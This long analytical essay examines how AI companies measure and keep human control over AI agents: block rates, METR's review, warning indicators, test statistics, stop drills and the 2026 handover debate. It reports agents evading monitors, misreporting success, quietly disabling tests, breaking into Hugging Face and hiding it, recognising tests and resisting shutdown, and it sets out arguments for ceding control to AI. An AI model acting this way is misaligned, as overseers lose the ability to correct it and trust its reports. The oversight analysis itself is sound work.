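| Allocation of compute | The share of computing power for AI research that goes to safety work | About 6% in the week of 13–20 July, or about 12% if only AI-driven research counts |

The levels of automation follow a scale from the research group Epoch AI. In more than 90% of the work, Claude had reached at least the level below, at which AI "collaborates" with people. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. According to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026), the company tracks the move from one level to the next because once AI leads, it may start making consequential decisions, such as which direction research should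 take.

The 26% figure shows how much work people have handed over, but not whether they check the results closely or approve them with little review. A single percentage also cannot distinguish routine engineering from choosing which experiments to run, and handing over those choices would matter much more for control.

About 30,000 agents were working inside Anthropic at the same time in August. A billion decisions in a month is about 370 a second. If 1,000 people had watched around the clock, each would have had to judge a decision roughly every three seconds. Almost all of the checking has to be automatic, so the block rate matters.

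It is also the easiest of the three figures to misread. One block in 47,000 decisions comes to about 21,000 blocks in the month, or nearly 700 a day. As 杨 points out, this is not the rate at which agents make mistakes or behave dangerously. Three very different situations would produce the same figure:

| Situation (illustrative) | Harmful decisions | Harmful decisions blocked | Harmless decisions blocked | Total blocked |
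|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good monitor and well-behaved agents | 21,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| A poor monitor and badly behaved agents | 200,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 21,000 |
| A jumpy monitor and very well-behaved agents | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20,000 | 21,000 |

In the second situation, 180,000 harmful decisions went through. To tell these situations apart, Anthropic would also need to publish the share of blocks that were justified and the share of known harmful actions that the monitor catches. A change in the block rate would be just as ambiguous, because the rate would fall whether agents behaved better or learned to avoid the monitor.

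An outsider can check compute usage more easily than a judgement about who led a project, and Anthropic calls compute one of the "most verifiable inputs" to AI research. But the compute figure doesn't measure results, and it depends heavily on which projects a company labels as safety work. Safety's share can also stay constant while the gap between safety and other work grows. If a company's total compute doubled and safety kept its 6%, the amount left for everything else would rise by nearly 16 times as much as the amount for safety.

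In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This doesn't show that Google's staff are more involved than Anthropic's, because Google counts code changes and Anthropic counts research work. A person who gives high-level instructions to an AI system is arguably steering it, so all the work that Claude "leads" at Anthropic might count as steered by a person under Google's measure. Without shared definitions, nobody can say which company has handed over more to AI. Neither figure shows whether the people involved could have caught a harmful change.

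### What could METR verify at Anthropic?

Companies choose what to measure and publish, so outsiders need some way to check. The most thorough attempt so far is METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

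The finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled rests mainly on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

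METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that growth in compute did not explain the acceleration. He also notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

In its public report, METR gives its conclusions, outlines its methods, and includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so readers can decide whether to trust METR but cannot tell whether another competent evaluator would have reached the same conclusions. This matters more than usual because METR found much of the redacted evidence ambiguous.

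Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the evidence could help other developers. This is fair, since a full report could have worsened the problem it described. But Anthropic decided what to hide and also had an interest in how the result looked.

A dispute over one sentence shows how an outsider with access to unpublished information can clarify a company's public claims. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would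 have been more informative than "less than two".

The wording mattered because Anthropic's policy has a threshold at about that point. As Cotra (2026) describes it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when capabilities are advancing twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI's own work is a plausible cause. Early in November, Anthropic said in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had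 already crossed an early warning threshold.

METR is also willing to reject a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the same risks and decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

These reviews make it harder for a company to mislead the public. A better arrangement would let several evaluators see the same evidence and make their estimates independently. If they agreed, readers could be more confident in the estimates without seeing the data, and if they disagreed, readers would learn how much the estimates depended on judgement. Anthropic says it plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them about as much access as its internal risk assessment teams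 have.

METR's assessment measured how fast AI research is moving. If that speed doubles, people have half as long to find and fix weaknesses in their safeguards. But even a perfect version of the assessment would not measure control, because it would not show whether the safeguards are working now.

### Warning indicators

Intelligence agencies face a similar difficulty when they try to predict an attack that has not happened. They list the signs they would expect to see beforehand, such as troop movements, and then watch for them. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, apply this method to AI. They propose seven indicators:

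- **scheming:** pursuing misaligned goals in secret while appearing to be aligned;
- **manipulation:** finding and exploiting vulnerable people, or coordinating with other AI systems to get round human control;
- **deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs;
- **self-preserving behaviour:** acting to avoid shutdown, correction or replacement;
- **unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, permissions or help beyond what people have allowed;
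- **goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing an aim that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation;
- **model and behaviour drift:** gradually losing alignment over repeated deployments.

An indicator is a type of behaviour that could signal loss of control, while an "indication" is documented evidence of it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues found indications of all seven. They then use the evidence to set a warning level:

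| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with consistent patterns |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, and measurable harm |
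| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, correction ineffective, and harm at scale with few ways to contain it |

The scale gives engineers and officials shared terms, and an organisation can decide beforehand what it will do at each level. But it can be hard to apply, because one incident may fit more than one level. The agents that broke into Hugging Face gained access nobody had given them, tried to hide what they had done, and harmed another company, which fits much of Level 4. They did this during an evaluation, however, which on its own would suggest Level 1. The scale needs a rule for such cases, and the safer one would be to use the highest level that any serious part of the evidence supports.

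Counting bad behaviour is also different from measuring control. A company that caught every deceptive agent within a second would have many indications despite its excellent control, while one with no monitor would have no indications and no idea whether it had control. Only Level 5 describes a failure of control itself, and a warning at that point is of limited use. The indicators would be more informative if each report also recorded who noticed the behaviour, how long that took, and whether anyone stopped it in time.

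### How much can a clean record prove?

If a company does test its safeguards and they never fail, the limit of 3/*n* mentioned earlier for shutdown drills also applies. If the chance of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The limit is the largest *p* that would still produce such a record at least 5% of the time. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

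| Failure rate the company wants to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 or more | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 or more | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 or more | About 3,000,000 |

At 100 trials a day, three million would take 82 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 million.

The trials must also be independent and representative of real use. Running one scripted test three million times gives almost no evidence about what would happen in other situations.

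The limit is much harder to verify if 1 in 1,000,000 is a *yearly* chance of losing control for good, as in the worked risk budget. A trial is then one model running for one year. If 20 frontier models run for a year without a disaster, this shows only that the yearly chance for each is below about 14%. Those 20 models would have to run for 150,000 years without a disaster to demonstrate the target, so it can't be established just by waiting to see what happens.

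Developers can do better by testing each part of the risk budget separately. They can stage attempts to measure how well monitoring works and run drills to measure how well shutdown works. They can't similarly measure how often a model will make a serious attempt in a year, so the cautious choice is to assume that it will make one. The chance that both monitoring and shutdown fail must then be no more than 1 in 1,000,000, for example with each failing at most once in 1,000 times. Demonstrating this requires about 3,000 trials of each without a failure, or 6,000 in total.

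Six thousand realistic trials would be a large programme, but a frontier developer could afford it. Reducing the number from three million requires the 3,000 shutdown drills to start with a model that has already beaten the monitor, because a single cause can defeat both safeguards. If the model made 10 attempts a year instead of one, the yearly risk would be about 10 times as high.

### Four incidents in 141,000 transcripts

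When a company does find failures, it can estimate their rate. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its evaluations in 2026 and found four incidents, or about one in every 35,000 transcripts.

Four is a small number, and luck affects small counts a great deal. If Anthropic could somehow repeat the same evaluations, it might find two incidents the next time, or seven. A count of four is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a long-run average of anywhere from about 1.1 to 10.2 incidents per 141,000 transcripts:

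| Estimate | Incidents per million transcripts | One incident in every |
|---|---|---|
| Low end | 8 | 129,000 transcripts |
| Central | 28 | 35,000 transcripts |
| High end | 73 | 14,000 transcripts |

The high end of the range is more than nine times the low end. A cautious company would plan for the high end, 73 in a million. It should also check whether the four incidents were separate events. If they all came from one badly built test, they are closer to a single piece of evidence, and the range should be wider.

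These figures are not directly comparable with a target of 1 in 1,000,000 for losing control permanently, because an incident in an evaluation is much less serious and the figures are per transcript, not per year. They are more useful for estimating how many incidents to expect at a given volume of tasks. At the central rate, a developer that ran 10 million similar tasks would expect about 280 incidents, so its staff would need to be able to handle several hundred rather than four.

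The result also depends heavily on what counts as an incident. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% of the sessions contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. Some agents merged code without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved it. Others reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it.

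Two per cent is about 700 times Anthropic's central rate, but this does not mean that one set of agents behaved 700 times worse. Zhang looked at ordinary work and counted acts that may have harmed nobody outside the project, while Anthropic's scan covered evaluations. Even so, a reader who saw only "four in 141,000" could easily conclude that agents almost never do such things.

### Why the measured rates may be too low

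The calculations so far assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in real use. The UN panel reports that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising test environments and at producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. Many small details can reveal that a scenario is a test, such as a company with no history, a password left in plain sight, or no sign of any other activity.

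When a model can recognise tests, fewer trials count as evidence of how it behaves in real use. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of them. Out of 3,000 trials without a failure, only 300 count, so the highest plausible failure rate is 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 1,000. If it recognises 99%, only 30 trials count and the bound is about 1 in 10. If it recognises every test, no number of trials can show what it would do when it believes its actions are real.

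Testers do not know how often models recognise that they are being tested. A model may say so in its written reasoning, but it may also recognise a test without mentioning it. To reduce this problem, testers can build tests from real work, changing as little as possible. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, since a large difference would itself be a warning.

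Some failures may also go undetected. If the program that scanned the 141,000 transcripts found only half of the incidents, the true count was eight. Researchers can estimate how many incidents they missed by reviewing the same material in two separate ways and comparing the results. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose a program finds 20 incidents and human reviewers find 10, with five on both lists. The program found half of the reviewers' incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at around 40. The two lists together contain 25, so about 15 remain undetected.

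This works only if the two reviews have different blind spots. If an agent has hidden an incident well enough to escape both, the estimate will be too low, and well-hidden incidents are the ones that matter most for control. Using two copies of the same AI model as reviewers would make the underestimate worse.

Finally, a record describes only past models. A company cannot simply add last year's clean trials to this year's, because the new model may be able to do things the old one could not. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the "monitorability" of AI systems, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make frontier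 models monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. A monitor's success rate with the current model therefore probably overstates how well it will do with the next.

### Stop drills and planted faults

A planted fault is a harmful or forbidden action that testers insert into normal work to see whether anyone catches it. Examples include the hidden failure in the driving simulator and the dangerous command that Anthropic slipped into its coding study. Because testers know how many faults they planted, they can calculate the share that the safeguards caught, which the block rate does not show.

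If Anthropic planted 1,000 harmful decisions among the billion made in a month and its monitor blocked 950, the catch rate would be 95%. Suppose people also reviewed a sample of the month's 21,000 real blocks and found that 80% were justified. The monitor would then have blocked 16,800 real harmful decisions. At a 95% catch rate, the total would be about 17,700, so some 900 would have got through. The company most needs to know how many got through, and nobody can work that out from the published figure.

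The weakness is that someone has to invent the faults. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) found that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them. If the catch rate in the example were 77% instead of 95%, the number that got through would be about 5,000. A company should therefore use several methods to create faults, have outsiders choose some of the faults, and publish the worst result as well as the average.

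A stop drill tests the rest of the process. Testers stage an emergency without telling the staff on duty and measure the time from the first harmful step until the agent stops. This measures all three terms of the time condition together: detecting, deciding and acting. The drill can also reveal problems that no test of the monitor would show, such as an alert sent to someone on holiday or an engineer who does not know they have the authority to act. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, most of the delay came after people had noticed something, and companies are least likely to test that part of the process.

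A company should report how many drills it ran, how many finished in time, and what went wrong in the slowest, rather than the average time, which can hide a failure. Suppose a company has 30 minutes before a certain kind of harm becomes permanent, and 19 of its 20 drills take 10 minutes while the other takes three hours. The average is 18.5 minutes, which is within the limit, but one drill in 20 finished too late. With only 20 drills, the true share of late responses could be as high as about 22%, at 95% confidence.

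Most drills will involve an agent that does not resist being stopped. The UN panel notes that AI systems in laboratory settings have violated their safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, so some drills need to include resistance. Testers can instruct a model to resist, or have a skilled person play its part with the same access. Neither perfectly reproduces a model that resists without being told to, and a more capable model may find methods the testers did not think of. Even so, if the shutdown procedure fails in one of these drills, the company learns of the weakness without an emergency.

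If the same team always designs the drills, staff will learn to recognize them, and so may the models, especially if records of old drills end up in training data. This is a good reason to have outsiders design some of them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes how independent evaluators could work inside a developer and test specific claims about its monitoring, including that monitors cover every internal use of AI, that they would detect an agent running without permission, and that they are themselves trustworthy. Trustworthiness needs testing because developers often build monitors from their own internal models, which may share the faults they are supposed to catch. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot of this approach with OpenAI. The proposal covers whether people would notice and disclose an agent's attempt to subvert a monitor,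 but deliberately leaves out whether they could contain it, so evaluators would still need stop drills to test that.

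## Who should hold control, and should any of it pass to AI?

Passing every stop drill shows that someone at a company can stop its agents, but not that this person should be the one to decide. The term "human control" does not specify who should hold that control. A dictator who understood an AI system, was accountable for it and could reliably halt it in time would meet all three parts of the criterion, even though everyone else would have no control.

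### Developers, states or the public?

Developers hold most of the control today. They know their systems best and can stop one in minutes, which helps when harm spreads quickly. But they lose money whenever they stop a system, and the people who would suffer from a mistake did not choose them.

States can compel a company to stop, and an elected government has some claim to act for its citizens. But its laws end at its borders, and it may depend on the companies it regulates for tax revenue and for the systems its departments use. A government in full control of a frontier model would have a powerful means of surveillance and force.

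The public bears most of the risk but cannot stop an AI system quickly, because people act through elections, courts and what they buy, which are all slow. Public control therefore has to mean the power to set limits beforehand and to replace whoever enforces them badly.

Full control by a few people would be dangerous even if the technology worked perfectly. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and workers, who could refuse to cooperate. A ruler with AI systems that did this work would need the cooperation of far fewer people. Better technical control makes the problem worse, because a system that reliably obeys its operator will do so even if the operator has bad intentions.

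Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises this worry in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), a reply to the essayist Scott Alexander. Alexander wants to keep open a plan in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI first, use their lead to make it safe, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as openly seeking national dominance, since both plans trust a small group because its members believe they are the good guys. Alexander's plan responds to a real difficulty, which is that if one company holds back, a worse one may get there first. That is a reason for the company to want a lead, but it doesn't let outsiders check what the company does with that lead.

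One remedy is to divide control, so that several bodies must agree before a developer releases a model. Suppose three bodies each wrongly approve a dangerous model 1 time in 10. If their errors are independent, all three will approve it only 1 time in 1,000. But dividing control also delays safe models. If each body also wrongly refuses a safe model 1 time in 10, at least one of them will refuse it 27% of the time. The protection is also weaker if all three rely on the same test report from the developer, since one bad report could mislead them all.

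### Technical and institutional control

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) examine how organisations could divide control in practice. They argue that organisations give control away, "one delegation at a time", until nobody is in a position to refuse, rather than AI taking it from people.

They distinguish two kinds of control. Technical control is the ability to monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide whether to use that ability. When OpenAI's staff traced the alert of 27 June 2026, they had technical control because they could have halted the test, but those on call saw no need to. Institutional control failed, and a better way to stop the test would have made no difference.

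Rosenbacke and colleagues want everyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI to answer three questions in public:

- Who inside the organisation can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

A satisfactory answer names a person, gives a date and a number that others can measure, and describes a stop that somebody has used or tested. An organisation that has never tested its stop should say so. In their view, the most informative number is how many decisions changed after someone challenged them. The number of stops is ambiguous, because frequent stops may mean either vigilant supervision or careless work beforehand.

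**Each important decision should have a named owner.** Before anyone acts on the decision, a record should show who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, and whether people can still undo the decision. The outcome should be added later. The record must also cover early choices, such as which incidents to class as minor, because these may have already determined the decision by the time of release. The public would see a summary with the owner's name, but only a supervisor would have the challengers' names, so that junior staff could object without being punished.

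Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. Without these, an agent can keep following an instruction long after the person who gave it has changed jobs.

Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome Anthropic's plan to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, but point out that an evaluator can only look, warn and publish. They propose an outside supervisor that could also halt a short, published list of actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set capability, or letting agents work outside a sandbox. Participating companies would all pay into a common fund, so that none paid its supervisor directly.

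The model is banking, where a supervisor can start with a question, then issue a warning, and then an order. Banking also shows how this approach fails. The Swiss regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor of AI companies would face the same temptation to wait, and would depend on the company for much of its information. The supervisor's knowledge and intentions therefore matter as much as a single operator's.

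**Two published times.** For each new generation of models, the company would publish how long it took to build and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose contents were fixed in advance. Suppose a developer finishes a model every 10 weeks, and its only review team needs 12 weeks for each:

| Model | Ready in week | Review ends in week | Newer models finished by then |
|---|---|---|---|
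| 1 | 10 | 22 | 1 |
| 6 | 60 | 82 | 2 |
| 11 | 110 | 142 | 3 |

Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog of unresolved findings "review debt". A second team would stop the backlog from growing, but each model would still have a successor before its review ended. They accept that the comparison has no natural threshold for danger, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality. The company would therefore also publish a rule on what reviewers must complete before the next step, and would treat that rule as its limit.

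Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review. The authors also acknowledge that the theories they cite don't prove that the measures would work. Their historical cases are better evidence that such institutions can exist than that they can keep up with frontier AI.

### Would publication alone change a decision?

For now, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask only for publication, because one company can publish without waiting for the others. Giving a supervisor the power to order a stop would require a contract, and a lasting system would require a law.

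Whether publication changes a decision depends on how other people respond. Suppose a company would gain $500 million by releasing a model before its review is complete, but would have to publish that an executive overrode a warning. If it sees a 10% chance that this would lose it a $1 billion customer, the expected cost is $100 million, so the company releases the model. If customers worth $6 billion had said they would leave in such a case, the same disclosure, at the same 10% chance, would have an expected cost of $600 million, and the company would wait.

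Publication might also improve decisions inside the company. An executive who expects their name to be published beside a warning they overruled may ask harder questions before overruling it. At OpenAI, a person named as responsible for the decision of 27 June might have wanted to know what the agents were doing on the network. A public summary a month later would have come too late to help Hugging Face.

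The effect can also be harmful. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their published death rates low by refusing the sickest patients. An AI executive might similarly choose whatever is easiest to defend, or have the real decision made before the record begins. They therefore want reviews to judge how well someone decided given the evidence available, whatever the outcome.

Publication alone would probably change close decisions but not the most profitable ones. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly concede this. They hope that buyers, insurers and investors will favour companies with good answers, and say that otherwise the first company to publish will bear the cost without any benefit. A contract would go further, but a company that stood to lose a lot of money by stopping could withdraw from it or move the work elsewhere. Somebody outside the company needs the legal power to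 block decisions that could lead to irreversible harm.

### Who should set the tolerable level of risk?

A supervisor with that power still needs a limit to enforce. In autumn 2024, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, 2025). Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that governments should be able to enforce them. They also agreed that a company should disclose when it crosses a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do then.

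The survey is better evidence of what specialists think than of what the public would accept, since most invitations went to the OECD's own network of AI experts. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that asking so many questions about thresholds may have suggested to respondents that thresholds are desirable.

*How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) argues against leaving the choice to companies by comparing AI with food and drugs, whose makers are not allowed to be the sole judges of their own products' safety. An AI company could set its own risk threshold, decide whether its model had crossed it, and choose what to do next. Newman, Raman and colleagues would not count industry bodies as independent either, because frontier developers provide almost all of those bodies' funding.

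The companies still make most of this choice themselves, as two agreements and one law show. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, covers the largest developers. On 29 September 2026, executives of the biggest US AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) gives a critical account of that commitment.

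| | Who sets the limit | What it binds anyone to do | What happens after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company, with "input from trusted actors" | Nothing in law. Companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds | No formal penalty |
| SB 53 | Each company, using the state's definition of a catastrophic risk | Large developers must publish a framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state | A civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
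| White House commitment | Nobody, in Görgen's account | Nothing in law. It encourages internal controls during training, a team to prevent unintended intrusions, and an external auditor | The Speaker of the House mentioned "consequences" but did not say what they would be |

Only the Californian law imposes obligations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include a model evading the control of its developer or user. A developer's framework must also address internal use, which many older policies leave out. The law sets the severity of harm but lets the developer choose the acceptable likelihood and the capability thresholds, so a company can comply by publishing a lenient framework and following it.

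The penalty is also modest. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of any such developer's revenue.

The Seoul commitments went further on paper, because they included a promise to stop. But each company makes that promise to itself and judges whether it has kept it. Anthropic withdrew a similar promise in February 2026, which shows how easily a company can change its mind. The White House commitment seems weaker still. According to Görgen, the auditor would report to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said would be each company's own board. No public authority would receive the reports.

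Görgen adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been planning their own standards body, and that governments outside the United States had no part in these decisions. People in Brazil or Kenya would bear part of the risk of an irreversible loss of control, but they have no say in decisions made in California or at the White House. Under the EU's Code of Practice, providers also write their own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI's proposed limits on superintelligence do not specify who would set them.

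How much risk to accept is a question of values, but finding the capability at which a model would exceed that risk is a technical question, which suggests giving the two tasks to different bodies. A legislature could set the tolerable likelihood and severity of harm after public hearings, an independent scientific body could translate these limits into capability thresholds, and developers could supply evidence without making the final decision. This arrangement fits what the surveyed experts wanted and, unlike a general call for "multiple stakeholders", specifies whose view prevails when the parties disagree. For irreversible risks, several countries would have to agree on the limit, which is the hardest part to achieve.

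### The dispute of autumn 2026

So far, all the candidates to hold control have been people. In November 2026, AI executives argued publicly about whether some of it should pass to AI.

Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills attributed this account to people familiar with internal discussions. He also cited remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In February, Amodei said that people will want to leave decisions to AI where lives or safety are at stake. In a 2024 essay, he sketched a possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources. He had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they decide less well.

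Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would slow or stop some automation, including AI that develops more powerful AI without enough human supervision.

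The AI executives say they want similar things. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already called a gradual handover of society's future "a terrible idea", according to Castro, and Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had also rejected a handover. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

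Outsiders disagree about whether to believe Amodei. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing, and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, that he supports a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's reply consistent with his other public statements and calls the Axios report's framing uncharitable, since everyone who uses a coding agent already hands it some decisions.

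Whether Amodei's distinction holds matters more than what he privately hopes for. The distinction is clear enough for a self-driving car, where passengers choose the destination and regulators can withdraw the software, but much less clear for AI research. Choosing which experiments to run is a task, but an AI system that makes thousands of such choices also shapes the next model, and people may be left with a model that nobody chose.

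Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that companies will give up control by carrying out their ordinary research plans, without ever having to decide to. She writes that even after the Hugging Face break-in, which might have led them to increase human oversight of the next generation of models, OpenAI and Anthropic intend AI systems to do most of the work of building better AI. People would read the results, review AI-written reports, and try to confirm that the work is still on course. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. People will not have enough attention to follow all the agents doing this work, so they will have to rely on AI to understand what AI is doing.

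She is surely right that people will examine a smaller share of the work, but that doesn't mean more harm will get through. In Anthropic's study of coding agents, an automatic classifier blocked far more dangerous commands than the human testers refused. But the people in charge would then depend on the classifier, and as AI systems build and test more of these monitors, fewer people will be able to tell when one has stopped working. The companies' plans would be easier to defend if they specified which decisions will stay with people however fast the research goes.

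Mowshowitz thinks nobody has a good alternative. As far as he can tell, every proposal for building superintelligence while keeping people in charge either involves something worse or would fail. One proposal he discusses, by OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, would use AI to monitor other AI and keep well-behaved systems ahead of misaligned ones. Mowshowitz notes that even this would need a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

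Competition is one reason to expect such arrangements to be unstable. If one of two otherwise equal companies waits for human approval, the other will move faster, and the first must drop the approvals or fall behind. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as roon, who says that organisations give more and more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal. Mowshowitz concludes that not building superintelligence is the only plan that avoids a handover without being at least as bad as one.

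The argument from competition is strong where nothing restrains competitors, but rules can restrain them. Airlines compete fiercely, yet none gains an edge by skipping inspections, because regulators would ground its aircraft. It is not yet clear whether anyone can enforce a comparable rule on AI developers in several countries. Until someone can, people who say that humans will stay in control are, as Mowshowitz says, expressing a wish without a plan to achieve it.

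### The case for handing over some decisions

Scott Alexander defends the idea of handing control to AI in an October 2026 essay, *Against Against Handover*. *AI: 'Handoverism'* (Parekh, 2026) summarises Alexander's distinction between two views. Successionists want AI to replace people as rulers of the Earth, even at people's expense. Handoverists put people's interests first, but think that aligned AI in positions of control might serve those interests best.

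The case for transferring control to AI starts from ordinary delegation, since people already defer to surgeons and autopilots whose decisions are better than their own. If human drivers killed 1,000 people a year in some country and automated cars would kill 200, insisting on human drivers would mean 800 more deaths a year. Mills reports that supporters of a transfer extend this reasoning to curing diseases and preventing disasters, and consider it irrational or even unethical to refuse once evidence shows that AI would do better.

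Speed is another reason to automate some decisions. If a hostile AI system can take over a network in seconds, a defence that waits for human approval is too slow. People then keep more real control by setting the rules beforehand and letting an automatic system apply them.

The most far-reaching argument for transferring control to AI is that human control always means control by particular people, some of whom are cruel or corrupt. An AI system that really cared about everyone might treat most of humanity better than whichever small group would otherwise command it. Alexander seems to favour a version in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned. He would then "rather let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity".

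### The case against

Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, asks how anyone could establish that an AI system was that benevolent. The comparison with cars is weak here because regulators can compare millions of journeys and withdraw a bad car, but people could hand over the direction of civilisation only once, and might be unable to correct a mistake by the time they discovered it. AI systems are also getting better at recognising tests, so years of good behaviour before the transfer would be poor evidence of how a system would behave afterwards.

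Her other objection would apply even to a perfectly kind AI. It is hard to see what democracy would mean if people no longer decided their society's direction, and most of humanity has not agreed to such a change. Many people would reject a wise and gentle dictator for the same reason. Amodei similarly says that society should never give up self-determination for efficiency or security.

Teslo also describes someone building AI at a large company who did not want a handover but thought it was inevitable, and who feared extinction more. Parekh reports that Teslo estimates 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view. This is one writer's impression after a few weeks in San Francisco, and no survey supports it. Whatever the true share, people who believe an outcome is inevitable have little reason to work on preventing it.

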